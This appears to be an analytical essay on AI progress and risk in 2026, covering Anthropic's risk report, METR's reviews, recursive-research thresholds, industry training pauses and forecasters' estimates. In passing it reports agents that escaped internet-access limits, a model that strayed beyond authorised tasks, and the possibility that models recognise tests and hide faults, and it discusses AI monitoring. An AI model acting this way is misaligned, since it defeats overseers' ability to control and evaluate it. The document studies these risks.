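According to rud.is, the August report, which covers February to July, raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in that estimate because models now score too high on its best tests of research tasks for the tests to distinguish between them.

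On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the faults it knows about would do little harm, that a severe and pervasive fault it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from most faults anyway. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they get bigger. Either would weaken several of these arguments at once. For example, a model that recognised tests could hide both its covert abilities and its faults from researchers.

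METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on automated research, which concerns the speed of AI progress, in much more depth than the section on misalignment. It had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff for the automated research review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the other review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

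METR judged that the models of 15 July posed little risk from automated research, but also thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. These views are compatible because a warning is useful only if it comes well before the danger. The warning applies at a speed-up of 2, and Anthropic had reported a speed-up below that. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold. The uncertainty in such estimates runs from about 1.5 to nearly 3, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

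The timing is more worrying than the disagreement. METR published its verdict on the July models on 5 November, about sixteen weeks later. By then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models and, at twice its old pace, had made progress that would previously have taken about seven and a half months. A review that takes sixteen weeks can show whether a company was right, but it comes too late to stop a model from helping to build the next two.

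Access may improve faster than these dates suggest. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, says in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that this review began well before the company's plan to have outside evaluators work inside it, and separately from that plan. Evaluators who are always there could examine a model before it starts work on the next one, but they would still need the company's permission to publish what they find.

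### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Zinner explains that Anthropic can reach the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which matters now, is for AI to double the company's pace of progress.

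Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. These comparisons can give different answers about whether the pace has doubled. For example, if Anthropic's models now gain 20 points a year on some index, that is twice an earlier average of 10 points but only 1.7 times an earlier sustained peak of 12. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that a continuation of the trend seem likely to bring still more acceleration. Someone who doubts that research automation will compound could therefore accept all of METR's measurements and still deny that Anthropic has met the threshold.

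Anthropic's public position changed several times within three months, partly in the documents it had to file before selling shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR stated |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration at less than 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic's filing warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
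| 5 November | METR finds that the July models may already have crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic's document on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, states that this model doesn't meet it, with some uncertainty |
| 10 November | Anthropic's filing states that it has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are consistent because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company thinks its research is going. Four days before the final filing, Cotra had concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the line. The company's policy lets it act on expectations as well as observations. This is sensible, because a benchmark score appears only after the research that produced it. But outsiders can't check an expectation they haven't seen. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't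 identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not publish them.

Anthropic also rewrote the definition recently. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the thresholds went from simple statements to more specific ones. The current policy took effect in July, the same month METR thinks the models may have crossed the threshold. A more specific definition is easier to check, and Anthropic still declared the threshold met under this one. But a company that writes the threshold, measures itself against it and announces the result can change the definition, the measurement or the announcement.

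Meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to protect and monitor its research more closely, but not to slow it down. The company plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and regular alignment assessments that include examining its models' internals. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone.

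These plans match the danger well. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may lose sight of some of its own processes, making them hard for any group of people to understand or control. But the plans rely on AI for much of the monitoring, so they work only as well as the AI monitors do. And according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, the company meant to have serious monitoring and protections against theft by the time it reached this threshold. It declared the threshold met while it was still "evaluating the implications", according to the filing.

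### What the pauses bought

OpenAI was the first of the leading companies to pause training after the summer's incidents. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools.

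The August pause allowed time to tighten controls, but another agent got past them within about three weeks of the pause ending. OpenAI caught this one quickly. At the end of September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests. That is a better result for oversight than the July attack, since OpenAI found the problem before releasing the model.

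Amodei first called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly on 12 September, so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, disagreed. The call was not binding, and METR found Anthropic itself moving at about twice its old pace in October.

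In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further and argued for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to govern the overall pace of development. He still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

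According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a news post about the essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. No incident caused the delay, and Amodei said the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

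The six-week delay is much less substantial as preparation time. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, and six weeks is about a seventeenth of two years. The delay is most useful if Anthropic had nearly finished the measures it needed. It also applies to the next model, so the models Anthropic already has can presumably keep helping its researchers during the delay.

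Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it gets better at detecting misuse. This lowers the risk that somebody uses them to do harm, but leaves outsiders with older models to test.

The most important of the new measures may be a short waiting period. Anthropic doesn't let a new model that advances the frontier do research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the period. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

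In Ord's terms, the rule sets a legal minimum on generation time. If companies needed each model's help to build the next, the required wait would limit the number of generations per year even if building took no time.

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Improvement in a year if each generation doubles software quality |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | about 67 million times |
| 60 days | 6 | 64 times |
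| 90 days | 4 | 16 times |

Anthropic's present rule would therefore do little to restrain a fast takeoff, but the rule Amodei proposes would restrain one. Even a 90-day wait would allow very rapid progress, and companies could partly avoid the limit by making each generation a bigger step or by using the previous model while they wait.

The exemption for safety work also lets safety researchers use each new model first. If the new model makes research one and a half times as fast as the old one, safety researchers would do three weeks' work in two weeks, while capabilities researchers did two. Over a 75-day wait, safety researchers would gain more than five weeks of work, but the gain is small unless the new model is much better or the wait is much longer.

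Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that such measures could be enough. On his reading, Amodei has to believe careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front and setting an example. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for future ones. The six weeks will make little difference if he is right, but could make a great deal if Amodei is right and other companies do the same.

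### How to tell whether safety is catching up

The simplest measure of whether oversight is keeping up is the time between a new model and an independent check of it. METR's verdict on the July models came about sixteen weeks after the models, while Anthropic has been finishing a new internal model every month or two. Oversight would catch up on this measure if outside evaluators finished before a model began to help with its successor, but it would fall further behind if reviews took just as long in 2027 and models came twice as often.

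METR could also repeat its attacks on the companies' monitoring systems with the same number of people over another three weeks. Finding fewer or less serious vulnerabilities would be a good sign, but only if the testers were as skilled as before and the companies had done more than fix the vulnerabilities they were told about. A company could also measure how long it takes to discover misbehaviour by its own agents. In July, OpenAI took a week after the attack had ended. In that time, a laboratory working at ten times today's pace would make as much progress as one makes in ten weeks today.

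The interesting result for automated safety research is now success on unknown failures rather than known ones. Researchers could secretly train a previously undescribed fault into a model, then give automated researchers and a human team the same time and computing power to find out what was wrong with it. If each new generation of agents found more of these faults than the last, AI would be helping with the part of safety work that is hardest to measure. If the agents only got better at lowering scores that people had already defined, while capabilities kept accelerating, the gap that Lermen describes would be opening.

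Anthropic's decision in January will be informative too, if the company explains it. If it publishes what it wanted to achieve and evidence that it succeeded before starting the training run, that would suggest that safety work can determine the schedule. Extending the delay would be stronger evidence, because the company would give up part of its lead. If training starts in January without an explanation, outsiders won't know what Anthropic did during the six weeks.

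## Do people who doubt research automation give lower figures for both?

Someone who thinks the feedback loop makes early arrival and catastrophe more likely should lower both estimates if they come to doubt the loop. How far each should fall depends on what they expect to happen without the loop, which very few people have published. The evidence about what people believe consists of a forum thread, two small expert studies, a set of interviews, and public reactions to METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace.

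### The arithmetic

Let a be a person's credence that research automation compounds, meaning how strongly they believe it on a scale from 0 to 1. Their probability for any outcome is then an average of two conditional probabilities, weighted by a:

P(outcome) = a × P(outcome if automation compounds) + (1 − a) × P(outcome if it doesn't)

A hypothetical forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the automation of AI research will compound. If it does, she puts the chance of very capable AI arriving within ten years at 80 per cent and the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent. If it doesn't, she puts them at 20 per cent and 8 per cent. Her overall estimates are therefore 68 per cent for early arrival (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and about 26 per cent for catastrophe. If a sceptic persuades her that the chance of compounding is only 20 per cent, both estimates roughly halve, to 32 per cent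 and about 12 per cent.

The result is very different if she thinks catastrophe is nearly as likely without the loop, perhaps because she worries mostly about misuse. The table shows this case and one in which she thinks the loop makes the outcome safer.

| Invented beliefs | Estimate when a = 0.8 | Estimate when a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival: 80% with the loop, 20% without | 68% | 32% |
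| Catastrophe: 30% with the loop, 8% without | 26% | 12% |
| Catastrophe: 30% with the loop, 25% without | 29% | 26% |
| Catastrophe: 15% with the loop, 25% without | 17% | 23% |

Each estimate changes by the change in her credence, *a*, times the gap between its two conditional probabilities. Her credence fell by 0.6, so a 22-point gap changes the catastrophe estimate by about 13 points and a 5-point gap changes it by 3. Both estimates fall if she thinks early arrival and catastrophe are each more likely with the loop than without it. Her catastrophe estimate rises if she thinks the loop reduces the danger, as people do when they expect a later start to mean more chips and more competitors.

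The same rule applies to timelines. If she gave early arrival a 75 per cent chance even without the loop, because she expected bigger computers to produce very capable AI within ten years, her doubt would lower her overall estimate only from 79 to 76 per cent.

All this assumes that her conditional probabilities stay the same when her credence changes, and whether they do depends on why she changed her mind. If she decided that a shortage of chips for experiments would stop progress from compounding, she might keep the same conditional probabilities. If she decided that current methods were running out of improvements, she should also expect less from AI in the world without the loop. Suppose she halved both of her figures for that world, to 10 per cent for early arrival and 4 per cent for catastrophe. Her overall estimates would then fall to 24 and 9 per cent instead of 32 and 12.

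A single credence also lumps together doubt about full automation and doubt about compounding. A fuller version of the example has three possible worlds.

| | People still do essential research | AI does all the research, without compounding | AI does all the research, and progress compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival in this world | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of catastrophe in this world | 8% | 20% | 30% |
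| Her starting credence | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After she doubts compounding | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| After she doubts full automation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Her starting estimates are 62 per cent for early arrival and 24 per cent for catastrophe. They fall to 47 and 19 per cent if she doubts compounding, and to 29 and 11 per cent if she doubts full automation. Her catastrophe estimate falls more than twice as far in the second case because she thinks AI systems doing their own research are dangerous even if progress is steady.

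The arithmetic describes one person changing her mind, and a comparison between people can look different. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.8 in the loop and puts catastrophe at 10 per cent with it and 2 per cent without it, for an overall estimate of about 8 per cent. Another has a credence of 0.2 but puts catastrophe at 60 per cent with the loop and 30 per cent without it, for an overall estimate of 36 per cent. The second person is far more worried despite doubting the loop, yet both would become less worried if they doubted it more. A survey could therefore find no correlation between credence in the loop and estimated risk, even though every respondent's risk estimate depended on the loop.

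### Lifland's figures by arrival date

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has published estimates close to the conditional ones this calculation needs. In *Forecasting thread* (2022), posting as elifland, he gave his probability of an existential catastrophe from AI for each of five periods in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with broadly human abilities) might arrive.

| Arrival of AGI | Chance of arrival then | Chance of catastrophe if so | Contribution to overall risk |
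|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.7 points |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 points |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4 points |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1 points |

The contributions add up to about 50 per cent. His estimate depends only slightly on when AGI arrives. If he had moved 20 points of probability from the 2030s to after 2060, his overall risk estimate would have fallen by 2 points. If he had become certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, it would have risen to 60 per cent.

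These figures don't isolate research automation. AI has presumably sped up AI research in more of the scenarios where AGI arrives early, so the gap between 60 and 45 per cent may reflect a faster takeoff as well as less time to prepare. Lifland called his estimates exploratory, said he was translating intuitions "very roughly" into numbers, and did not define AGI in the post.

In the thread, Lifland assigned 10 points of the 50 per cent chance that humanity avoids catastrophe to worlds where alignment is fairly easy. He assigned 20 to worlds where people solve it mainly through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems in aligning stronger ones, and 20 to worlds where governments and companies also slow down to allow time for this work. He thought a later date would help most in the second group by giving the safety field time to grow, but he worried that it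 might also give researchers less time to study strong systems.

So help from AI is part of his reason for hope. Someone who shared his view and then decided that AI would never be much use in research would have less to fear from a fast takeoff, but would need another basis for some of those 20 points. Doubt about automation would therefore raise the conditional risk in the world without automation, which would offset some of the fall.

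### What the expert studies measured

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree about AI risk. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, and the other 13 participants were experts in relevant fields. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting. The median sceptic put in about 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

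The institute asked participants for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the world economy below a trillion dollars a year or the population below a million. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Several of the participants who became less concerned attributed this to events such as politicians taking more interest in AI risk, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

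Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their estimates. One of the best concerned autonomy, including whether AI systems could avoid being shut down when operating outside a controlled environment. The institute calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants by roughly 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

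The institute gave an example of a fairly informative crux, with the same weighted average as above. A concerned participant starts at 25 per cent. She sees a 20 per cent chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent. Otherwise, it would rise to 29.7 per cent. A sceptic who starts at 1 per cent might go up to 3.4 per cent after a worrying answer. Even after learning a fact they considered important, the two would still have quite different estimates.

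This is evidence against the idea that one near-term fact explains most of the disagreement. It is weaker evidence about research automation, because a system might resist being shut down without being good at AI research, or be good at AI research without resisting shutdown. Participants also disagreed about how long it would take AI to far exceed people in every relevant field, and believing in the feedback loop directly affects that estimate. But they disagreed too about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond, and someone could change their mind about the loop without changing any of those views.

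The two groups agreed much more about the long run. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. The groups therefore seem to have differed mostly about timing, so anything that shortened a sceptic's timeline should bring them closer together. However, the institute changed both the period and the range of outcomes in that question, so some of the agreement may come from counting harms short of extinction.

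The participants' general outlook is another possible common cause. Sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from what happened to large mammals when humans reached their continents. Someone who thinks the world changes slowly will probably expect advanced AI later, doubt that it will kill everyone by 2100 and find an intelligence explosion implausible. Their survey answers would look the same if doubt about the loop had lowered both estimates. But if this person came to believe in the loop, the other two estimates might hardly change.

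Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, who rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Those who agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" were more likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", with a correlation of 0.33. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

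A correlation of 0.33 means that one answer accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in the other. This probably overstates the link between dates and risk. The statement about AGI being far away also includes an opinion about whether to worry, so people who weren't worried had a reason to agree with it whatever date they expected. Differences between professions may also explain some of the correlation, since the ten or so safety researchers in the sample disagreed strongly with both statements. Respondents in industry were slightly less likely than academics to say that AGI was too far away, but more likely to say that the risks were overstated, which is the opposite of the overall pattern.

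In Field's survey, "timelines" refers to when people think society should build AGI, not when they expect it. People who wanted AGI as soon as possible tended to see AI as a controllable tool and the risks as exaggerated. Reading their answers as forecasts would wrongly suggest that people who expect AGI soon are the least worried.

None of the nine statements was about research automation. The closest was "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI", which only 27 per cent accepted. People who rejected it were more likely to say that AGI was too far away to worry about (the correlation between the two statements was −0.31). This fits the view that doubting current methods lengthens timelines, but someone can accept that current methods will produce AGI without expecting a feedback loop from automated research.

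Field also found that respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar things such as self-preservation, were less likely to think the risks overstated. This correlation was weaker, at −0.23. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may go looking for the arguments.

Larger surveys have asked for dates and risks, but their headline results don't show whether the people with short timelines also gave high risk estimates. Field reports that in AI Impacts' surveys, the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061, and about 40 per cent of respondents gave more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes. If, for example, half of a sample had short timelines and 40 per cent had high risk estimates, the share with both could be anything from none to 40 per cent, and the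 individual answers are needed to find the actual figure.

### What researchers said in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

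Sixteen of the 25 interviews also contained doubts about explosive growth, on technical grounds such as limited computing power. At least 11 people must therefore have both expressed such a doubt and named automation among the gravest risks. This is the best available evidence that people can doubt explosive growth and still worry about automation, though someone who briefly mentions a doubt in an hour-long interview may not assign explosive growth a low probability.

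The reasons people gave help explain the overlap. In 18 interviews, researchers said automation would amplify other risks, and one said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17 interviews, they feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Neither concern requires progress to keep accelerating. Six people mentioned concentration of power, which depends more on compounding progress.

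There is some support for the opposite pattern too. Another group of interviewees, mostly academics, didn't rule out automated research but had little concern about it, often because of the same technical limits. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought the path to automation was clear, while more of the academics expected major obstacles. This suggests that people who strongly doubt automation worry less about it. We can't tell from these interviews whether they also worry less about AI as a whole, because the interviewers didn't collect each person's probabilities for both arrival and catastrophe.

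The difference between companies and universities could have other causes. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and interviewees at companies said their leaders encouraged discussion of these scenarios. One academic feared being thought "a bit of a crackpot" for raising them. Company staff had also seen earlier objections fail up close, while sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Any of these could affect a person's views on automation, timelines and risk at once.

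The sample wasn't random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through personal connections or recommendations from other interviewees. An AI system sorted the transcripts by position on some of the main questions. One person devised the themes, and no second reader checked them. The interviews took place more than a year before METR's report, and some of the doubts may have weakened since.

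### Who changed their mind after METR's report

METR's report was close to a natural experiment because it gave many people the same evidence about research automation on the same day, and some of them had already published forecasts. If expecting research automation is a common cause of both estimates, people who came to think it more likely should have shortened their timelines and raised their risk estimates.

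Within a week of the report, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, and they named the report as the most important reason. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected the earliest date, had previously given only an even chance of one before 2029.

Alarm also rose. Kokotajlo described himself as "scared, sad, and angry", and Lifland was very worried that humanity might lose control within a year. Lifland and colleagues wrote in their summary that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one for self-improvement would put people in an extremely bad position. But the summary gives new dates without catastrophe probabilities from before and after the report, so it doesn't show how much their risk estimates changed.

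Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects similar statements. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. She expects AI systems produced by the feedback loop to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". That expectation is conditional on the loop running, so it belongs in the first term of the formula. It doesn't include how likely she thinks the loop is, or how likely systems able to overpower humanity would be to do so.

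Readers can easily mistake statements like these for higher estimates of catastrophe overall. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AI able to take over will arrive eventually, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it will then take over. If she raises the chance that it arrives by the end of 2027 from 10 to 55 per cent, her risk of a takeover by systems that arrive by then rises from 5 to about 28 per cent, but her overall estimate is still 50 per cent. She has good reason to be much more frightened about the near term, though her view of how dangerous AI is has not changed.

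Judging by his 2022 figures, Lifland might be in roughly this position. His median date for AGI that year was around 2050. If he had kept the same estimates of risk for each arrival date, becoming certain that AGI would arrive before 2030 would have raised his overall risk estimate by less than 10 points. But he may have revised those estimates in the four years since, and evidence of a fast takeoff might have raised his estimate for early arrival.

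Tom Davidson of Forethought separated the two changes of mind explicitly. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), published a week after the report, he made a strong update towards AI fully automating AI research soon, but only a moderate one towards progress then accelerating. He divided the loop into three links and considered how much he had learned about each:

- **Better models supply more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did, because a moderate improvement in models recently brought a large increase in labour.
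- **More labour produces more total research effort.** He raised this one somewhat. He takes the doubled pace, without faster growth in computing power, to rule out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage of chips could still slow research later, and he had always considered that the most plausible form of the argument.
- **More research effort produces better models.** He raised this one only a little. Part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and not from extra effort.

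Davidson points out that a sceptic can't simply reject the first link. If AI labour didn't speed up progress, ordinary research must be yielding more than people thought. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up therefore has to raise their estimate of one of the links. This is a good argument against ignoring the report, but it overlooks the possibility that the benchmarks overstate progress.

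He gave no catastrophe estimate, but his reasoning indicates what would affect one. Even without acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he doesn't think society can handle that. So in the three-world example, his catastrophe figures for automated research with and without compounding would be fairly close. Evidence that AI can automate research would raise his estimate a good deal, and evidence that its progress compounds would raise it less.

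Zvi Mowshowitz said his updates towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks were minor because he had already made the major ones, and he was surprised that METR's own staff had been surprised. He thinks that if recursive self-improvement comes this quickly, it will probably go very badly and is likely to kill everyone. Someone who already has a credence of 0.9 in the loop can't raise it by much, so the lack of change in Mowshowitz's risk estimate isn't evidence that the loop has no effect on it.

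Sceptics are harder to classify. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly overstate the length of task that AI can complete in practice. He reports that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied. He therefore has reason to expect a longer timeline, but his estimate of the risk of catastrophe could still be high or low.

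Mother Jones also reports that some observers who used to be more sceptical have partly changed their minds, while one sceptic of an intelligence explosion thought METR's report was "missing too much", a reasonable objection given Anthropic's redactions. Reactions therefore depended heavily on how much people trusted METR, and those who already trusted it tended to be worried already.

In the natural experiment, people who became more confident in automation changed their estimates in the expected direction, but the size of the change can't be estimated reliably. The group is also small, and its members' changes of mind are not independent observations, since several of the people quoted are colleagues and Cotra and Christiano are married. The central question is about doubt, but nearly everyone whose reaction is on record became more confident or did not change their view. If their conditional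 estimates stayed fixed, a later loss of confidence would reverse the shifts in their timelines and risk figures, but nobody has yet recorded that happening.

### A survey that would isolate the effect

The studies so far can't answer this question because none of them asked the same people for their credence in research automation and for their estimates of timelines and risk with and without it. A survey could do this in a few questions if it precisely defined the three worlds in the earlier example. Full automation could mean, as it does for Ryan Greenblatt, that dismissing every human researcher would slow AI progress by only about 5 per cent. Compounding could mean that the pace then keeps rising for two years without more staff or chips.

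Respondents would give the probability of each world, then estimate for each one the chance that a named capability arrives by a fixed date and the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The survey should ask about extinction and permanent loss of human control separately, because people mean different things by catastrophe. It should also ask for overall estimates in a different section. If someone's overall estimate of catastrophe is 25 per cent but their conditional answers imply 12, at least one set of numbers doesn't represent what they believe.

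The answers would show how much of the gap between two people's estimates comes from their disagreement about the loop. Suppose the forecaster at the start of this section, with a credence of 0.8 and a catastrophe estimate of about 26 per cent, is compared with an invented sceptic. He has a credence of 0.2, and puts catastrophe at 5 per cent with the loop and 1 per cent without it, which makes about 2 per cent overall. If she adopted his credence, her estimate would fall to 12 per cent, closing more than half of the gap. If he adopted hers, his would rise only to about 4 per cent, closing a tenth of it. Doubt about automation can therefore greatly lower a worried person's estimate and still explain very little of why a sceptic's is low, so researchers would have to report both calculations.

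A survey would need about 200 people, nearly twice as many as Field had, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.2 at the usual level of significance. Comparisons between professions would need about that many in each. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and they may have been mostly people with strong views, so researchers could draw names at random from lists of conference authors and pay people to answer.

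Correlations alone still couldn't show whether people give low figures because they doubt the loop or because they generally expect the world to change slowly. To tell these apart, researchers need to see the same people change their minds, and giving them an essay to read probably isn't enough to do that. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and found at most slight shifts towards concern, which could have been due to chance.

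A better approach would be to question people before and after the next major piece of evidence. METR might repeat its assessment of Anthropic in a year, for example. Beforehand, each respondent would state the probability that the speed-up has reached fourfold, and what they would believe about automation, dates and catastrophe if it had. These answers must be consistent with their current estimates. Someone who now puts the probability of catastrophe at 25 per cent, gives a fourfold result a 20 per cent chance and would move to 35 per cent if it occurred must expect to drop to 22.5 per cent if the result is lower.

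After METR published, the researchers would ask the same people again. The most informative respondents would be those who had become less confident in automation. If their dates moved later and their catastrophe estimates fell by about as much as they had predicted, expected automation would be a common cause of both for them. If only their dates moved, their worry about catastrophe must have come from something else.
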